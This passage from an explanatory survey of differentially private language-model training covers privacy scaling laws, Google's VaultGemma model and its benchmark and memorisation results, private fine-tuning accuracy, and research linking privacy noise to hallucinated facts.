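The average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1, so the noise outweighs it in the largest model. That model's training plan is close to what scaling laws for non-private training recommend, but it did very badly at most privacy budgets. The smallest model's gradient has little noise relative to its size, but the model has too few weights to represent language well. The best plan depends on ε, and a plan chosen with the scaling law for private training matched the best of the three plans with a fifth of the computation.

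Extra computation eventually stops helping. Above the privacy wall, larger batches no longer reduce the noise-batch ratio for a given number of steps, more steps increase it, and a larger model receives the noise on more weights. Only data from more people or a larger ε lowers the ratio. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found that the loss stopped improving at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. Below the wall, σ can hardly fall any further, so more data or a larger ε helps little unless the batch also grows.

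The best private models are therefore much smaller than the best non-private ones. At 10²² operations, the best size was about 10⁸ weights with privacy and 10¹⁰ without. For ε between 1 and 10, good training plans used 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model well would require data from a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and about 10²³ operations.

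The method assumes that batch size affects learning only through the noise-batch ratio. Its predictions for larger batches rest on that assumption, because all the experiments used batches of 1,024. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) supports the assumption, finding that in private language models with about 30 million weights, the privacy noise was 26 to 192 times as large as a bound on the error from sampling the batch. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) cautions that the very large batches of private pretraining make the noise small relative to the gradient, so rules derived for heavy noise may need changes.

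### VaultGemma

Google applied the scaling laws to VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that it trained with differential privacy from the first step and released openly in September 2025. Most private language models start from a model pretrained without privacy, so the pretraining text has no protection. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives σ = 0.614, an average batch of 517,989 sequences and 100,000 steps. That is about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over a 13-trillion-token dataset, compared with 20 billion tokens under the usual rule of 20 per weight. Google refined the scaling laws before training, and the final loss was within 1% of their prediction.

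These settings also fit the noise assumption. The noise vector at each step is only about 0.04 times as long as the clipping threshold, but about 27 times the bound on the sampling error. Because σ is so low, the simple formula greatly underestimates ε. With about 12.7 billion sequences, it gives ε ≈ 0.14, while the accountant gives 2.

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google packed short documents together and split long ones, so a sequence does not necessarily correspond to one document or one person. A document that fills ten sequences has a worst-case guarantee of ε = 20. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. In the model's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in one sequence but can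 generally supply one that occurs in many. They recommend user-level protection where developers can link text to people.

The table compares VaultGemma with a non-private model of the same size (Gemma 3 1B) and with GPT-2 from 2019. The last column shows the approximate score from guessing. For BoolQ, it shows the score from always answering "yes", which is correct for about 62% of the questions.

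| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 25% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% | 25% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% | 50% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – | 33% |
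| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% | 62% |
| TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% | About 0% |

On ARC-Challenge and BoolQ, VaultGemma does no better than a model that ignores the questions. The gap between the private and non-private models is widest on TriviaQA, which tests recall of specific facts. Privacy may not explain all of it, because VaultGemma was trained on shorter sequences and uses the data and recipe of the older Gemma 2 series. Google trained only one final model of each kind, so nobody knows how much these scores would vary between runs.

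Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly so. It never did, while every non-private Gemma model sometimes did. With no matches in a million samples, the true rate for this test is probably below three in a million. The test detects only verbatim or near-verbatim copying, and the sample covers less than 0.01% of the training sequences.

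### Fine-tuning language models

Private fine-tuning lowers accuracy even when the starting model is good. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with Llama 3.2 1B, whose pretraining was not private, over three seeds. The models sort news articles into topics (AG News) and decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI).

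| Model and task | No privacy in fine-tuning | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AG News | 90.1 ± 0.3% | 77.1 ± 0.4% | 75.3 ± 0.3% |
| VaultGemma 1B, AG News | 90.7 ± 0.2% | 83.9 ± 0.3% | 82.5 ± 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MNLI | 79.5 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 0.1% | 46.2 ± 0.9% |
| VaultGemma 1B, MNLI | 59.9 ± 0.0% | 37.7 ± 1.7% | 36.3 ± 1.1% |

Most of the loss occurs between no privacy and ε = 8, and reducing ε from 8 to 3 adds only one or two points. Clipping and training settings may therefore matter as much as the noise. On MNLI, VaultGemma at ε = 3 is only slightly better than a constant predictor, which would score about 33%.

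### Privacy and hallucination

A private model that fails to learn a fact may leave it out or invent a false one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested for invented facts by fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and no pretraining data from after 2020. They used 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 231 newer ones on science and 124 on AI, and the privacy guarantee covered sequences of 512 tokens. Each fine-tuned model then wrote articles given only their titles. Another language model split each article into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The table shows the average share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

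| GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Fine-tuning without privacy improved results on the AI articles by about five percentage points. Most of that gain disappeared at ε = 16, and all of it at ε = 8. The differences from non-private fine-tuning were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles when averaged by topic. The published confidence intervals come from resampling topics, so they do not capture how much the result would vary between training runs.

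Five computer science students also checked claims from 30 of the AI topics. On topics where both models scored at least 50%, the students found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. This suggests the harm from private training is larger than the automatic scores indicate, though the students and the automatic checker often disagreed about individual claims.

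In the same test on pretrained models, VaultGemma scored 43.2% on AI articles and 39.5% on science articles, while Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9% and 50.4%. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's pretraining data but has twice as many weights, scored 49.4% and 50.3%. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%), which cannot have been trained on them because it is older than the articles.

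Ramesh and colleagues attribute the effect to the models spreading their probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, after private fine-tuning. On many topics, the private models made more false claims than the non-private model despite having lower perplexity, a measure based on the loss. Scaling laws that minimise the loss may therefore not minimise hallucination.

Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes over the data. Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or 6 it learned none even with 60.

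These thresholds probably do not carry over to large datasets. The experiment used only 30 facts, which appeared 580 times in total per pass, and at a fixed ε the noise-batch ratio shrinks as the dataset grows. VaultGemma answers 11% of trivia questions at ε = 2, so a model can learn widely repeated facts during private pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand hospital records is closer to the GPT-2 experiment, and a fact about a rare disease may appear in only a handful of those records.
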